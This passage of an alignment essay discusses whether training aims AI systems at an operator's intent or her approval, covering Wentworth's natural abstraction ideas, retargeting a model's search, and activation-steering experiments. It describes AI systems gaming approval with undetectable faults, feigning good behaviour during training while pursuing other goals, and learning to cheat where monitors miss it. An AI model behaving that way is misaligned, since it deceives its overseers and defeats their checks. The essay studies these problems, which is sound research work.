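An automatic score is a poor proxy for what an operator wants, and she can often see the difference once someone shows her the code. Her approval is a much closer proxy, and if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, AI systems are at least as likely to represent her approval as her intent.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay made a similar objection. Besides a concept of human values, an AI that predicts people very well will probably have concepts of what various groups *say* about values, and these will fit better if the training data consist of what people say. Having many such concepts raises the chance that one of them fits best. Wentworth replied that this was basically the source of his 10 to 20 percent estimate. The objection corresponds to the case in the calculation above where approval takes only 10 bits to specify.

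Another commenter lists things that might correlate with human values during training, such as smiles, dopamine levels, presses of the reward button and money in the bank. Training might narrow the AI's possible goals to this group without determining which one it pursues. An AI that then pursued any one of them hard enough could break its correlation with the rest.

Alignment researchers often worry that a system trained for some goal will learn only a rough approximation of it. Wentworth's partial answer is that this is less likely if the goal is a natural abstraction, because many different predictors will learn it more or less correctly.

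A commenter replied that a system can learn the concept perfectly as part of its model of the world without making it part of its goals. It could then use its knowledge of what the trainers want to behave well during training while pursuing a different goal. On this view, learning the concept early might even make deception easier, because the system would understand its trainers before it had goals of its own. Another comment gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips because of an accident in training. It may know perfectly well that its builders intended something else, but it will still choose between plans by how many paperclips they would produce.

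The engineer could reduce the number of misleading ratings by rating a repair again a month later, after customers have used it, or by having a specialist inspect the code before she rates it. These ratings would better separate approval from intent. But a capable agent may produce faults that neither she nor the specialist can find, and the difference between approval and intent matters most in those cases.

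Punishing detected cheating has a similar weakness. METR warns that punishment may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and cites experiments in which this happened. It suggests that developers instead fix the scoring code each time a model finds an exploit, so that cheating no longer raises the model's score.

The commenter who raised the problem of what people say also tentatively suggested that if researchers could find the representations of those rival concepts and temporarily remove them during training, the system might settle on the real one. Nadaf's experiment comes close to testing the mechanics of this. He removed a set of directions throughout training, and the broad trait did not develop.

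He had to remove the trait during training, because it survived when he edited the weights afterwards. In one test it re-formed almost entirely within the part of the network he had cleared. Removing it during training also made the model lose the narrow behaviour he was trying to teach. If approval and intent overlap as heavily in a model as they do in ordinary conversation, removing one could damage the other.

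### Connecting the planning to the concept

Yudkowsky doubts that training can reliably aim an AI at a chosen target, even when the target matches a fairly simple concept inside the AI. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect training to do this either, and that his hopes generally depend on other ways of targeting a system, such as "retargeting the search".

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* describes a way to set an AI's goal directly. Researchers would first find the AI's own concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as the user's intention. They would then find the part of the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal, and rewire it to pursue that concept. People would choose between intent and approval as the goal, instead of leaving the choice to training.

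Using the concept to specify the goal requires that the concept exist in a form people can find and that the AI have a general search process that can work on one goal as well as another. Wentworth thinks people have something like this search process. He lists the tasks a colleague took on over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He accepts that most people act out of habit most of the time, and that a person whose search was permanently fixed on one goal would be very unlike a normal human.

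One commenter doubts that capable AI systems will work this way. Searching every possible plan would take far too much computation, so an efficient system will consider only a few, perhaps ten. Most of its intelligence will then lie in how it comes up with those ten, and changing the goal used to choose between them may achieve little. Another commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which gets much of its speed from rules of thumb about which positions lead to a win. Those rules would be almost useless if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible.

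Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. He also points out that a general system constantly has to set itself new sub-goals, so it needs a search process that accepts different goals. Only the outermost search, which sets the overall aim, would need rewiring.

The coding agent probably falls somewhere in between. Its skill at repairing software is useful for almost any aim an engineer might have, so it would still be useful if the agent's goal changed. But training on automatic tests may also have given it habits, such as checking how the scoring works before it starts, that push it towards one particular aim and could remain after its goal changes.

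The concept itself also poses difficulties. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, an essay responding to Wentworth's proposal, accepts that an AI may have concepts corresponding to what people care about but argues that these concepts could be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept can be good enough for prediction and still be a poor goal, because a planner that searches widely will find the cases where the concept gives the wrong answer.

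Wentworth thinks the work would be more like writing out the target in the AI's own concepts than finding one variable. He guesses this would be easier for "user intention" than for "human values". He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligent system, where choosing a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Nobody has yet rewired a planner the way he describes. The nearest experiments steer a model's activations towards a trait. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. They then steered it towards honesty, using a direction they had found in the model before the harmful training. The rate fell to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method. The steered model also did better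 than the original Llama-3.3-70B on a separate test of honesty.

The direction for honesty was evidently still usable after the harmful training, so a designer might be able to find a concept once and rely on it through some later training. But about half of the misaligned answers remained, and the intervention shifted the model's activations without giving it a goal.

Honesty is also easier to locate than intent, because researchers can collect statements they know to be true or false. To rewire an agent to serve the engineer's intent, they would first have to find a direction that responds in opposite ways to an honest repair and a false report that pleases her. If they mistakenly chose the direction for approval, the agent would pursue her approval, and her ratings would give them little sign of the error.
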